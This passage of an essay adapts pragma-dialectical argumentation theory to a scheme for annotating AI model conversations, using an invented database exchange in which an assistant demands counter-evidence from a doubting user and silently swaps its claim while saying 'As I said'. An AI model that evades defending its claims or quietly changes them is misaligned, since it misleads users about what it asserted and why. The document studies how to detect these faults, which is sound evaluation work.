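Personal attacks show a similar effect. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012) reports two experiments in which participants judged insults less unreasonable when the insults resembled critical questions about someone's claim to be an expert. "You know nothing about cars" is fair criticism of a speaker who has just cited his own expertise in cars, and an insult can be made to look like that kind of criticism. As with threats, the ratings of the disguised attacks were close to the neutral point.

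The experiment on appeals to consequences comes closest to testing a shifted standpoint, because a disguised appeal blurs the line between a factual claim and a recommendation. Van Eemeren and Garssen gave 31 adults 35 dialogues. In an open appeal, a speaker argued that the sun will never stop functioning, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. In a disguised one, a speaker argued that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an advantage in job applications. Participants rated the open appeals 2.10 on average and the disguised ones 3.13. The eta squared of .48 covers differences among four kinds of reply, including sound ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of the disguise alone.

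Each of these dialogues began with a sentence stating the factual question under discussion. Even with that question in front of them, participants became more lenient when a speaker blurred it. Users of an assistant don't get such a reminder, and by the tenth message they may not remember exactly what the assistant first claimed.

None of these experiments tested a disguised shift in the burden of proof. Van Eemeren and Garssen suggest that researchers next study arguers who make it hard for the other party to ask critical questions. A long, well-organised answer from an assistant might have this effect without containing any suspicious phrases.

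Pragma-dialecticians conclude from the ratings that people overlook disguised violations. But participants may have recognised a threat phrased as advice and judged it a smaller offence than an open one. Seven-point ratings can't distinguish these explanations, though asking participants to describe what the speaker was doing might. In either case, untrained readers' ratings would be a poor standard for scoring subtle cases, because their judgments will sometimes differ from those based on the rules.

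### Whether resolving a dispute is enough

Suppose a user and an assistant start by agreeing that whatever the user's grandmother did with her pans was right. The user doubts that soap harms pans, the assistant points out that the grandmother never used any, and the user stops doubting. Neither has broken a rule, but the user now believes without good reason that soap harms pans.

Since the early 1990s, the philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel have objected that people can follow the pragma-dialectical rules and still reach an unjustified conclusion. *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges* (Garssen and van Laar, 2010) quotes their example of two voters who both believe that the most handsome candidate should win. The voters discuss who that is, follow all the rules, reach agreement and vote accordingly. In *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*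 (2006), Siegel and Biro describe one white racist talking another out of voting for a black candidate by appealing to the prejudice they share. They argue that a belief reached through discussion is reasonable only if the reasons for it show that it is true or make it better justified. The philosopher Christoph Lumer likewise objects that beliefs reached by following the rules may be "false, unacceptable, and unjustified".

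Garssen and van Laar accept the description of the voters but deny that the voters have argued badly. They say that people need argument most where there is no agreed way to determine the truth, and that an onlooker who rejects the voters' premise could be mistaken, since handsomeness might turn out to indicate political strength. They leave the assessment of premises to the relevant disciplines and the choice of starting points to the parties, who can open a separate discussion about any starting point they come to doubt.

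Biro and Siegel objected that two parties might agree to use a bad form of inference, such as the gambler's fallacy, which treats a coin as "due" for tails after a run of heads. Garssen and van Laar answer that agreeing on a form of reasoning is not enough, because the form must also help the parties to criticise the standpoint. If it doesn't, the parties have reached at most a "pseudo-resolution".

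Part of the disagreement is about what arguments are for. Pragma-dialecticians prefer criticism to justification because they think justification has no satisfactory stopping point. Siegel and Biro reply that evidence can justify a claim without making it certain, and that a chain of reasons can stop at a well-supported one until someone challenges it. They add that van Eemeren and Grootendorst give reasons for their own theory and presumably consider them good. Garssen and van Laar answer that stopping until someone raises a challenge already amounts to adopting a dialectical starting point. They also say that pragma-dialecticians can consistently speak of "justification" because they use the word to mean an arguer's public response to criticism.

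In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010), Siegel and Biro objected that Garssen and van Laar had in effect conceded the main point by restricting the theory to whatever starting points the disputants choose. Garssen restated in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines* (2023) that the procedure tests whether a standpoint can withstand criticism and was never meant to produce consensus about the truth. Siegel replied again in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments* (2024), so the dispute is still open.

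A coding scheme doesn't have to settle which side is right. Siegel and Biro are right that following the rules doesn't make a conclusion true, and Garssen doesn't claim that it does. An assistant that demands that a doubter disprove its claim is still at fault, even if the claim is correct. Garssen and van Laar also note that both sides regard their approaches as complementary, with one judging the argument and the other judging how people conduct the discussion.

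The objection seems more serious for assistants than for two people of roughly equal knowledge. Users often ask because they don't know the subject, so they may accept any starting point the assistant proposes. An assistant could then lead a user to a false conclusion without breaking any of the rules. Evaluators therefore need to check the facts separately, and they shouldn't take a low count of violations as a sign of accuracy.

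### Other standards

Pragma-dialectics has several rivals, and two replies from the soap dispute show how they differ. When the user asks why soap is bad for cast iron, one assistant explains that standing water rusts the pan, changing the claim without acknowledging it. Another responds by asking the user, "Can you show otherwise?"

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed four maxims for cooperative conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Researchers have used these maxims to label dialogue. An annotator could use them to catch the reply about standing water, which isn't relevant to the question about soap. Grice's theory also helps explain why a user might miss the problem. Listeners assume that a remark is relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so, and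 this user may decide that washing with soap somehow leaves the pan wet for longer. The maxims are less useful for the burden of proof. "Can you show otherwise?" is brief, clear and relevant. It gives too little information, but the maxims don't cover who must defend the claim. Annotators would also have to judge what the assistant believes in order to apply the maxim about sincerity.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued common types of argument and attached critical questions to each. For an appeal to expert opinion, the questions are whether the source is an expert in the right field, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion rests on evidence. These questions are good for exposing weak support, but the argument about standing water would pass most of them because it is a decent argument for not soaking the pan. An annotator would notice the problem only by writing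 down the original claim and checking the argument against it. The questions don't apply to "Can you show otherwise?" because it contains no argument.

*Informal Logic And Pragma Dialectics* (2006) lists the kinds of dialogue Walton distinguished: quarrel, debate, persuasion, inquiry, negotiation, information-seeking and education. Each has its own goal and criteria for success, and a real conversation can move from one to another. When a user asks "Why?" to learn something, an assistant that demands counter-evidence is treating the user as an opponent in a debate. Annotators could use these dialogue types to explain a shifted burden of proof. They could also use Walton's critical questions for Rule 8, since pragma-dialecticians use critical questions there too.

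Walton belonged to the informal logic movement, whose members usually judge a finished argument and imagine a dialogue to find objections to it. *Informal Logic And Pragma Dialectics* proposes tight rules for this dialogue. The respondent may not significantly change the conclusion, because that would create a new argument. Nor may the respondent make the questioner defend something instead, because the original argument would then go unassessed. In principle, these rules cover both shifted standpoints and shifted burdens of proof, and they are clearer about the former than the wording of Rule 3 is. But they presuppose a complete argument, and an assistant may have asserted only that one should never use soap, without giving reasons. They also forbid changes that a real discussion should allow, such as openly withdrawing an exaggerated claim and defending a more modest one.

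A different approach starts from probability. In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn study how convincing people find personal attacks and connect this with how reliable the source seems. In the soap dispute, annotators using this approach would judge how much each reply should change the user's belief. Facts about standing water should barely affect a belief about soap, and "Can you show otherwise?" supplies no evidence. This would address some of Biro and Siegel's concerns, but annotators would have to estimate the strength of the evidence in every reply and would still not know whose turn it was to provide evidence.

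*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes principles for language models that draw partly on pragma-dialectics. Models should give arguments that suit the task and context (relevance), consistently provide evidence for their claims (responsibility), and encourage conversation instead of closing it down (freedom). It is a position paper that argues for a design without testing whether it works. Its criticism of existing models rests on a few ChatGPT replies from April 2025, which Musi and colleagues call anecdotal, including one to a child who wanted help persuading their parents to buy a new smartphone.

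As a remedy, they wrote a prompt for four "parrots" that question the user, rebut arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. They tried it on ChatGPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and reprinted a short dialogue from each. In the ChatGPT dialogue, the parrots start with questions rather than advice. One asks for compelling reasons why the child needs the phone, and another asks what arguments the child has already considered.

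The responsibility principle would catch "Can you show otherwise?", because the assistant gives no evidence for its claim. The relevance principle would probably catch the reply about standing water, though "takes context into account" is too vague for annotators to apply consistently. The parrots' habit of questioning the user is harder to assess. "What reasons do you have?" is a fair question to a child who has claimed to need a phone, but it shifts the burden of proof if the assistant asks it instead of defending its own claim, so a grader that always rewarded such questions would sometimes reward a violation.

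Musi and colleagues also criticise ChatGPT because its standpoint "remains fixed throughout the interaction", with no room for negotiation. Some willingness to change position is desirable, but a grader based only on this criticism could credit an assistant for quietly replacing "never use soap" with "don't leave the pan to soak". The pragma-dialectical rules are better suited to detecting shifted standpoints and burdens of proof because they require annotators to record who put forward each standpoint and whether that party has since defended it or openly withdrawn it.

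## Preparing an assistant exchange for coding

Annotators need to make that record before looking for violations. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "Database A is the fastest for your workload" (turn 1, or T1). The user asks, "Why the fastest?" (T2), and the assistant answers, "Have you seen a benchmark where it loses?" (T3). The user replies, "No, but you made the claim" (T4), and the assistant says, "As I said, A is a dependable choice" (T5).

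T3 and T5 both look wrong, and an annotator might want to label them straight away. But T3 would be a fair question to a user who had claimed that A often loses benchmarks, and T5 would be a fair reminder if the assistant had already called A dependable. Annotators can rule out such explanations by working in a fixed order:

1. Decide whether there is a difference of opinion at all.
2. Write out each standpoint.
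3. Assign the roles of protagonist and antagonist for each standpoint.
4. Mark the dispute as non-mixed or mixed.
5. List each party's commitments turn by turn.
6. Look for violations.

Van Eemeren and Garssen teach their students a similar order. The students first identify the dispute, parties, standpoints and roles, then the stages and arguments. They evaluate the discussion only when this "analytic overview" is complete. Leaving the violations until last also protects against bias, because an annotator who has already decided that T5 changes the subject may word the claim in T1 to make the change look as large as possible.

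### Deciding whether there is a difference of opinion

A difference of opinion needs a standpoint and some doubt about it. T1 contains a standpoint, but "Why the fastest?" doesn't quite show that the user doubts it. Someone who believed the assistant might ask the same question to learn how A works, or the user could mean "Why does speed matter here?" T4 makes these readings unlikely, since "you made the claim" would be an odd reply from a user who only wanted to learn about databases.

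In *Coding relevance* (2019), Macagno sorts moves in classroom conversations by a version of Walton's kinds of dialogue and gives each kind a starting point. Information sharing starts when one party lacks information that the other has, deliberation starts from a practical decision, and persuasion starts from a doubt about a viewpoint. Most assistant chats probably begin as information sharing or deliberation, but some change along the way. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006), Prakken notes that information seeking can turn into persuasion when, for example, participants disagree about whether a source is credible. Annotators therefore have to check every turn for doubt instead of classifying the chat only once.

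Suppose a user asks which port the database PostgreSQL uses by default, and the assistant answers "5432". The answer is a claim, but nobody doubts it, so the assistant has no duty to defend it yet. If the user replies, "Are you sure? My colleague says 3306," the assistant has a standpoint to defend.

Drafting tasks are harder to code because the assistant writes on someone else's behalf. A cover letter it drafts might include the sentence "I am the strongest candidate you will interview this year." That claim is the applicant's, not the assistant's. But if the assistant adds, "This opening will get you an interview," it has put forward its own standpoint.

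A user's doubt can also reveal a standpoint when the assistant seems to have asserted nothing. Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, explains that every speech act comes with conditions, such as that someone who asks a question wants the answer. If the listener doubts that a condition holds, the speaker may have to defend the claim that it does. A user who asks, "Why did you leave out my degree?" gives the assistant a standpoint to defend, roughly that the letter is better without the degree.

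In role play, the assistant's words may belong to a character. For example, a user practising negotiation might ask the assistant to play a pushy car dealer. If the assistant then says "Prove to me that it isn't the best car on the lot", it is doing what the user asked, and coding the line as a violation by the assistant would be a mistake. If the user leaves the role play and asks whether that model really has a good safety record, the assistant answers for itself again.

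Van Eemeren and Garssen tell students to treat an exchange as a critical discussion even if it doesn't look like one, unless the preconditions for such a discussion clearly aren't met. This is a good default once somebody has expressed doubt, but applying it to every reply would lead coders to find disputes where there are none, such as in a simple answer about a port number. Coders should label replies outside any dispute "not applicable" and exclude them from the violation rate. Otherwise, an assistant that mostly writes poems would have a low violation rate just because few of its replies involve disputes.

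### What kind of activity an assistant chat is

Visser lists doctors' consultations, political interviews, parliamentary debates and advertising among the activity types that pragma-dialecticians have studied. An assistant chat is none of these, and it is probably a mistake to look for one activity type that covers all chats, because a single chat can contain a cover letter, a port number and an argument about databases. It makes more sense to divide a chat into episodes, each with one purpose, and to assign an activity type to each episode.

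When a user wants facts or advice, the closest match is a consultation. The client has a problem and usually knows less about the subject, the adviser makes a recommendation, and the client decides what to do. The client can doubt the advice without having any expertise, and the adviser has to defend it.

Advisers also ask many questions, and most of them shift neither a standpoint nor the burden of proof. A doctor who asks, "Have you taken this drug before?" needs the answer to choose a treatment. "How many writes per second do you expect?" is the same kind of question. T3 is harder to excuse in this way, because a user who answers "no" gives the assistant no information about the workload.

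The comparison with doctors is imperfect because doctors have training, a licence and a professional body that patients can complain to. That is partly why a patient may reasonably accept "This is the standard dose" without further argument. An assistant has no such backing, so annotators shouldn't excuse it from defending its advice merely because they would excuse a doctor.

Users can also change the conventions. A user who writes "Challenge everything I say" turns a consultation into a debating exercise, in which the assistant is expected to demand evidence. Even then, it can only demand evidence for the user's own claims.

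Macagno observes that a classroom conversation's purpose is fairly easy to identify when the teacher sets it, but harder or even impossible when students talk freely among themselves. In an assistant chat, the user normally sets the purpose, often in the opening message. Annotators should copy that request onto the coding sheet and replace it when the user asks for something else.

### Writing out the standpoints and the roles

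In pragma-dialectics, "reconstruction" means rewriting a conversation as a critical discussion. Visser describes four operations: deleting what is irrelevant to the dispute, adding what the parties left implicit, substituting clear wording for unclear wording, and rearranging the parts. In an assistant's reply, deletion would remove the greeting, the praise for the user's question and any advice that nobody disputes. Without deletion, annotators would have to track dozens of claims from a single long answer.

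Substitution can hide shifted standpoints. If an annotator paraphrases T1 as "A is a good database for this user" and T5 as "A is a good choice", the two claims look the same. The coding sheet should therefore contain the assistant's exact words next to any paraphrase. Annotators should also preserve anything that makes a claim stronger or weaker. In T1, this means the superlative "fastest", the restriction "for your workload" and the absence of "probably". The assistant didn't say which databases it was comparing A with, so the annotator should mark this as unclear rather than fill it in.

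Words such as "I think", "why" and "because" help annotators find standpoints, doubts and arguments, but Visser warns that such indicators aren't always reliable. For example, "As I said" normally introduces a repetition, but nothing in the exchange shows that the assistant had called A dependable before T5.

The assistant is the protagonist of the claim that A is the fastest, and the user is the antagonist. The user has no standpoint about A's speed, so the dispute is non-mixed. The user's assertion "You made the claim" is about the conversation and doesn't commit the user to thinking that A is slow. At T5 the assistant also becomes the protagonist of the claim that A is dependable, which nobody has doubted so far.

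### Commitment stores and Prakken's six moves

Annotators can track what each party has to defend by using a commitment store, a public list of a participant's commitments. Charles Hamblin introduced the idea around 1970, and designers of dialogue games still use it. A dialogue game is a set of rules specifying which moves participants may make, when they may make them, and what happens to their commitments. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), for example, the participants' stores are public so that each can be held accountable, and a separate store contains what they have all agreed on.

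Prakken reviewed persuasion games of this kind and found six common moves. In the table, p stands for any claim and S for a set of reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | Adds p | why p; claim not-p; concede p |
| why p | Challenges p and asks for reasons | No change | p since S; retract p |
| concede p | Admits p | Adds p | None |
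| retract p | Declares that they are not, or no longer, committed to p | Removes p | None |
| p since S | Gives reasons for p | Adds the reasons, and in some systems p itself | why or concede, for any of the reasons |
| question p | Asks the other party's opinion on p | None listed | claim p; claim not-p; retract p |

Prakken illustrates the moves with a conversation about a car. Paul claims his car is safe, Olga asks why, and Paul says it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but claims this doesn't make the car safe. Paul asks her why it doesn't. She answers that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then points out that the car's maximum speed is very high, and Paul gives up his claim.

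Olga's claim that the car isn't safe makes the dispute mixed, so Paul's "Why?" is legitimate, although in T3 a request for the other party's evidence is suspicious. Annotators have to update the type of dispute whenever someone makes a new claim.

The airbag ends up in both stores, but only Paul used it as an argument. For this reason, some games distinguish assertions from concessions and require speakers to defend only their assertions. The distinction is useful for assistant chats. A user who says "Fine, let's assume that A handles the load" has conceded the claim for the sake of argument, so the assistant can't later ask the user to prove it.

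Dialogue games also differ in how they treat silence. In one that Mackenzie published in 1979, a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. This rule would work badly for assistants' replies, because an answer may contain thirty claims, and responding to one doesn't mean the user has accepted the rest.

After "why p", the typical replies are to give reasons for p or to retract it. T3 contains neither. Prakken calls these replies "typical" because participants are obliged to give them only in a loose sense. Some games allow a participant to postpone an answer or ignore an irrelevant challenge. Others allow a participant to raise a point of order, for instance that the challenger must show the claim to be unwarranted. Annotators can use a missing reply to find turns worth examining, but they still have to check whether the assistant had a good reason for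 not giving one.

### The commitments in the database exchange

Visser uses a table to track an invented dialogue about a delayed train, listing the moves and both parties' commitments turn by turn. The table below does the same for the database exchange and adds a column for unmet requests. "Fastest" is short for "Database A is the fastest for your workload", and "dependable" for "A is a dependable choice".

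| Turn | Move | Assistant's commitments | User's commitments | Unmet request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, assistant | Claims "fastest" | Fastest | None | None |
| T2, user | Asks why | Fastest | None | Reasons for "fastest" |
| T3, assistant | Asks whether the user has seen A lose a benchmark | Fastest | None | Reasons for "fastest" |
| T4, user | Says no, and that the assistant made the claim | Fastest | Has seen no such benchmark; the assistant made the claim | Reasons for "fastest" |
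| T5, assistant | Claims "dependable", and claims to have said so before | Fastest; dependable; has said "dependable" before | As at T4 | Reasons for "fastest" |

The request for reasons stays open from T2 to the end, so T3 is a candidate for a shifted burden of proof. "Dependable" first appears at T5, in a sentence that presents it as a repetition, so T5 is a candidate for a shifted standpoint. "Fastest" stays in the assistant's store because the assistant never withdraws it. If the assistant had said, "I can't show that A is the fastest, but I'd still call it dependable," the annotator would have removed "fastest" and closed the request. The row for T1 would stay the same because a retraction, as Visser explains, cancels a commitment without changing what the speaker said earlier.

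The user's "No" commits the user only to not having seen a benchmark that A lost. An annotator who recorded this as "A doesn't lose benchmarks" would give the assistant a concession that the user never made.

T3 is less clear because the assistant may have been implying that A must be the fastest since no benchmark shows it losing. That would be a reason, though a bad one. The assistant's words don't commit it to this argument, so the annotator could enter the argument with a question mark and check whether the assistant relies on it later. At T5 the assistant doesn't mention benchmarks, so there is little reason to credit it with the argument.

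### What the Critical Discussion Game covers

Software that could keep these tables and reject bad moves would save a lot of work. Visser, Budzynska and Reed (2017) built what was, to their knowledge, the first executable version of the pragma-dialectical model, which they describe in *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies*. Two people, or a person and a computer, can play the game online.

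The game starts with a standpoint, a set of shared starting points and a commitment store for each player. In Visser and colleagues' example, the standpoint is "Britain should disarm" and one of the starting points is that promoting non-proliferation is good. The protagonist has to begin with an argument of the form "My reason for p is q". The antagonist can then accept the argument, doubt q, or doubt that q supports p. If the antagonist doubts q, the protagonist can have both players check whether q is among their starting points. If the antagonist doubts that q supports p, the players use an outside procedure to test the inference. The game ends when the antagonist accepts the standpoint or the protagonist retracts it.

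These rules make several fallacies impossible. In the opening argument, p must be the stored standpoint, so the protagonist can't defend "Britain could disarm" instead. The reason q can't be the standpoint itself, which blocks the simplest kind of circular argument. And because retracting the standpoint ends the game, the antagonist can't go on to conclude that Britain should not disarm.

Visser and colleagues explain the need for the rule about p with an example that is close to T5. Bob calls Dundee a very interesting city, and when Alice asks why, he says that it has "some interest" because it is near the Scottish Highlands. His reason may be perfectly good, but he has weakened the standpoint. (The change in T5 is larger, because being dependable isn't a weaker way of being fast.)

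The game has no moves for the confrontation and opening stages and assumes their results. It allows only non-mixed disputes about one positive standpoint, which the protagonist defends with a single argument. It leaves out strategic manoeuvring and argument schemes, and without the schemes it can't be used to detect a hasty generalisation. Visser and colleagues say that it doesn't yet deal with straw men or evading the burden of proof, because it excludes mixed disputes and negative standpoints.

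Most of the database exchange therefore falls outside the game. T1 and T2 belong to the stages it assumes, and T3 can't occur because the protagonist's first move has to be an argument. A game's designers can decide which moves exist, but an annotator has to deal with anything an assistant writes.

The game compares stored propositions, whereas an annotator has to compare sentences. The game's check rejects "could disarm" because it isn't the stored standpoint, but it would presumably reject a harmless paraphrase too. The game is a good model for the annotator's table, but with free text the annotator has to decide whether "A outperforms the alternatives on your queries" is still the claim from T1.

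### Designing the coding sheet

A coding sheet for the two faults could look like this.

| Field | What the annotator enters | Example from the database exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | The user's request, copied | Not shown; presumably a request for advice on a database |
| Standpoint | The exact words and the turn | "Database A is the fastest for your workload" (T1) |
| Dispute | None, non-mixed or mixed | Non-mixed |
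| Unmet request | What the user asked for, and when | Reasons (T2, repeated in T4) |
| Burden of proof shifted or evaded? | Yes, no, cannot tell or not applicable | Yes, at T3 |
| Standpoint shifted? | Yes, no, cannot tell or not applicable | Yes, at T5 |
| Evidence | The words that decided the answer | "As I said" (T5) |
| Outcome, after a "yes" | Put right or left standing | Left standing |

The designer first has to choose whether to code single sentences, whole replies, or pairs of turns. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on labelling single sentences with Prakken's six moves, given the two previous turns, and found that they often confused "why" with "question". Sentences are a sensible unit for listing commitments because one turn can contain several moves, as when Olga concedes the point about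 the airbag and then makes a counterclaim.

Single sentences are a poor unit for verdicts. An assistant asked to defend its claim that program A is fast might open with "Have you seen a benchmark where it loses?" and then spend three paragraphs explaining why A is fast. An annotator who judged only the opening sentence would report a violation, even though the reply contains a full defence. It seems best to judge the whole reply against the request it should answer, which may not be in the previous turn, and to quote the sentence that decided the verdict.

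Annotators should also see everything up to the reply or, if the chat is very long, an up-to-date commitment table with the relevant quotations. With only the two previous turns, someone coding T5 would see T3 and T4 and know that the assistant had made a claim, but not which one. In Macagno's scheme, coders compare a move with the preceding ones and with the overall goal of the dialogue, because a move that doesn't fit the previous turn may still serve that goal.

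Later turns are more of a problem because T4 helps explain what the user meant by T2, but the assistant didn't have T4 when it wrote T3. Annotators could judge each reply using only the earlier turns, then read on and note separately whether the user clarified the doubt or the assistant later defended its standpoint. This would also show which violations depend on hindsight.

Annotators answer a separate yes-or-no question for each fault, because a reply can both shift the standpoint and evade the burden of proof. For example, an assistant that answers a request for reasons by defending a different claim may have changed its standpoint and left the original claim undefended. If annotators had to choose one label, some would pick the first fault and some the second, and they would appear to disagree even if they had noticed both. Robinson and colleagues allowed exactly one label per sentence,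 and Macagno gives each move one grade, which works if the categories exclude each other. Macagno's coders also answer yes-or-no questions in sequence: whether a move fits the goal of the previous moves, whether it addresses their topic, and whether it can contribute to their point.

Verdicts also probably shouldn't depend on whether a sentence is a "why" or a "question", because the models easily confused the two. T3 is a question in form but may work as a challenge. Annotators can skip the label and check whether the assistant asked the user for evidence, and for which claim.

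Coders may disagree when they grade violations by severity, though some violations do seem worse than others. Macagno uses the grades relevant, weakly relevant and irrelevant. In one example, a student asks a chemistry teacher why she is trying to light magnesium with a candle and not a light bulb. She answers that she wouldn't have brought the candle if she hadn't tried it first. Macagno calls this weakly relevant because the student would have to supply four unstated premises to turn it into a reason against the bulb. Another coder might well find three premises, or five. He illustrates the scheme with conversations from Portuguese classrooms but reports no figures on whether coders agree when they use it.

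A simpler scale for assistants' replies would record what the assistant does after a violation. A violation is "put right" if the assistant later defends the claim, withdraws it or admits the change, and "left standing" if it does none of these before the transcript ends. This scale doesn't measure how bad the violation was, and it makes assistants look worse when users give up early. But annotators can check it against the text without deciding how unreasonable a reply feels.

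Finally, annotators need a "cannot tell" option, because yes-or-no answers don't record doubt. In one of Macagno's cases, a student in a chemistry lesson on energy explains how an electric generator works. Macagno codes the explanation as irrelevant but admits that this is controversial, because it depends on whether the teacher wanted only a chemical explanation. Neither Macagno nor Robinson and colleagues offered a "cannot tell" option, so their work doesn't show how well it would function.

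Annotators may use "cannot tell" for anything difficult, so they should have to write down what is missing, such as an earlier turn, a clear statement of the standpoint, or any sign that the user doubted it. For example, if T2 were the user's last message, an annotator could enter "cannot tell" for T3 and write, "The user may only have wanted to know how A works."

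## Testing whether the standpoint has shifted

In the database exchange, the assistant claims that A is "the fastest for your workload" (T1). After two requests for reasons, it answers, "As I said, A is a dependable choice" (T5). It has replaced its own standpoint about speed with one about dependability and presented the new one as unchanged. An assistant can also misstate the user's standpoint, which is a straw man. If the assistant here had answered "Why the fastest?" with "You're wrong to write A off", it would have attacked a view the user never expressed.

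Annotators should code these two faults separately because they require different comparisons. To find a straw man, annotators compare the user's words with the assistant's account of them, but to find a shift like T5, they compare two of the assistant's own statements, which may be many turns apart. Users are probably better at catching straw men than shifts, since they know what they think but may not remember exactly what the assistant claimed.

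### Why the shift needs its own label

The wording of Rule 3 covers straw men but not T5, though its purpose, as van Eemeren and Garssen describe it, covers both. Three other rules may also apply, depending on what the assistant does next. If it argues that A is fast because A is dependable, the reason is irrelevant and breaks Rule 4. If it later treats "fastest" as successfully defended, it breaks Rule 9. If it switches to a phrase like "A performs best", which could refer to speed or reliability, it breaks Rule 10.

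T5 doesn't clearly break any of the four rules. Annotators who notice the same replacement could enter different rule numbers, and one who follows the text strictly might enter none. A single label, "own standpoint shifted", lets them all record what they saw, with a separate field for any rule that clearly applies. But nobody can then report the total as the number of Rule 3 violations.

### The test in four steps

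1. Write down the standpoint before and after, in the assistant's exact words.
2. Compare the two in content, scope, strength and qualifications.
3. If they differ, check whether the assistant announced the change.
4. Check whether the assistant offers reasons for the new claim as reasons for the old one.

In step 2, content is what the claim says about its subject, for example that A is fast. Scope is the range of cases the claim covers, such as "your workload" or "most workloads". Strength is how much the claim asserts and how firmly, so "the fastest" is stronger than "fast", and "is" is stronger than "may be". Qualifications are conditions and exceptions, such as "once you've added an index".

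*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests comparing two claims by looking for a situation that one permits and the other rules out. If a rock held 1.49 percent water, "roughly 1.5 percent" would be true but "exactly 1.5 percent" would be false. The annotator can distinguish the claims this way without knowing how much water the rock really holds.

This comparison clearly shows that the standpoint changed between T1 and T5. Neither claim follows from the other, since A could be dependable but slow, or it could be the fastest database but crash every week. The T5 claim is about dependability instead of speed, is no longer restricted to the user's workload, and uses an ordinary adjective instead of a superlative. Neither claim is otherwise qualified. The assistant doesn't announce the change and, by saying "As I said", implies that there was none.

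Step 4 adds nothing at T5 because the assistant gives no reasons. But suppose it had written, "A has had no outages in two years, so my recommendation stands." The lack of outages supports the claim that A is "dependable", but the assistant would be using it to defend the claim that A is "fastest".

An assistant can add a new claim without replacing the old one. If it had written "A is also dependable", it would have added a second standpoint without pretending that it was the first. Annotators should label a shift only if the claims differ, the assistant hasn't announced the change, and it presents the new claim as the old one. It can do this with words such as "As I said" or by using reasons for one claim to defend the other. An assistant that only adds a claim may still be evading the burden of proof, but annotators need a different test for that.

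Kaliutau's experiment suggests that judges miss changes unless they write out the four comparisons for every pair of claims. He took 80 passages and altered one expression in each, for instance changing "often" to "always". A language model then reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models, including the one that had done the rewording, judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They wrongly approved the altered claim 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points more often when the surrounding text had also changed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the change to "always" when the rest of the passage was unchanged, but approved it in the reworded passage and called it "minor".

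When Kaliutau told the models to check points such as frequency, scope and certainty, wrongful approvals fell by 24.0 to 76.0 points. He didn't test the checklist on faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so it may also have made the models reject harmless rewording. The rewording in his tests often introduced other possible changes of meaning, so style alone doesn't explain the extra approvals. Still, a long assistant reply surrounds a changed claim with new text in much the same way.

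### Why checking the moves isn't enough

A dialogue game that recorded only Prakken's types of move would accept T5. As a new "claim", T5 is legal in any game that lets speakers postpone an answer. If the program parses T5 as "A is the fastest since A is dependable", T5 even has the right form for a reply to "why". To detect the shift, the program has to compare what the claims mean.

In Robinson and colleagues' game, a language model checks whether a speaker's existing commitments already entail a claim before adding it to them. The check is meant to avoid duplicates and would be a poor test for shifts. "A is one of the fastest" follows from "A is the fastest", so the program would not count the weaker claim as new, and the assistant could switch to defending it unnoticed. A test for shifts has to check entailment in both directions.

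Software that looks for contradictions would also miss T5, because a database can be the fastest and also dependable. But research on contradictions shows how much earlier turns matter. *VISTA* (2025) tested a fact-checking system on dialogues in which a model contradicts itself. In one comparison, giving the system the full dialogue raised its F1 score by 61.2 points out of 100. F1 combines how many of the contradictions a system finds with how often its alarms are right. Weaker models gained most from a ready-made list of earlier claims, which is what a commitment table provides.

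*SKG-Eval* (2026) also keeps a turn-by-turn record of an assistant's commitments. It checks for "silent forgetting", among other failures, in which the assistant drops an earlier commitment without acknowledging it. This is close to what happens to "fastest" at T5. Annotators need a narrower version that counts silence only when the user has asked about the standpoint, because an assistant doesn't have to repeat a standpoint in every reply.

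*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still to testing whether models can detect an unannounced shift. The researchers generated pairs of conversations and planted one flaw in one of each pair. In 88 of the 652 pairs they kept, the assistant contradicts an earlier claim by quietly changing a qualifier or the emphasis, for instance from "primary factor" to "one of several factors". In the better conversation, the assistant stays consistent or says what has changed. The 21 models tested had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The weakest models often labelled these contradictions as evasion. For T5 that label would be half right, which is another reason to ask about the two faults separately.

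### Changes that look like a shift

Assistants should be able to change their minds, explain themselves and restate a user's view. The invented replies below differ as little as possible, but those in the last column are faulty.

| Legitimate move | Situation | Legitimate reply | Faulty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open retraction | The user asks why A is the fastest. | "I take back what I said. A is dependable." | "I stand by what I said. A is dependable." |
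| Concession to a good argument | The user shows a benchmark in which A writes data slowly. | "That changes my claim: A is the fastest for reading data." | "That fits my claim: A is the fastest for reading data." |
| Clarification | The user asks, "Fastest at what?" | "I meant the fastest at running your queries." | "I meant the fastest to install." |
| Charitable paraphrase | The user says, "A is useless for serious work." | "You think A can't handle heavy use. It can, and here are the figures." | "You think A can't store data. It can, and here are the figures." |

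The faulty paraphrase is a straw man, and the other three faulty replies are shifts in the assistant's own standpoint.

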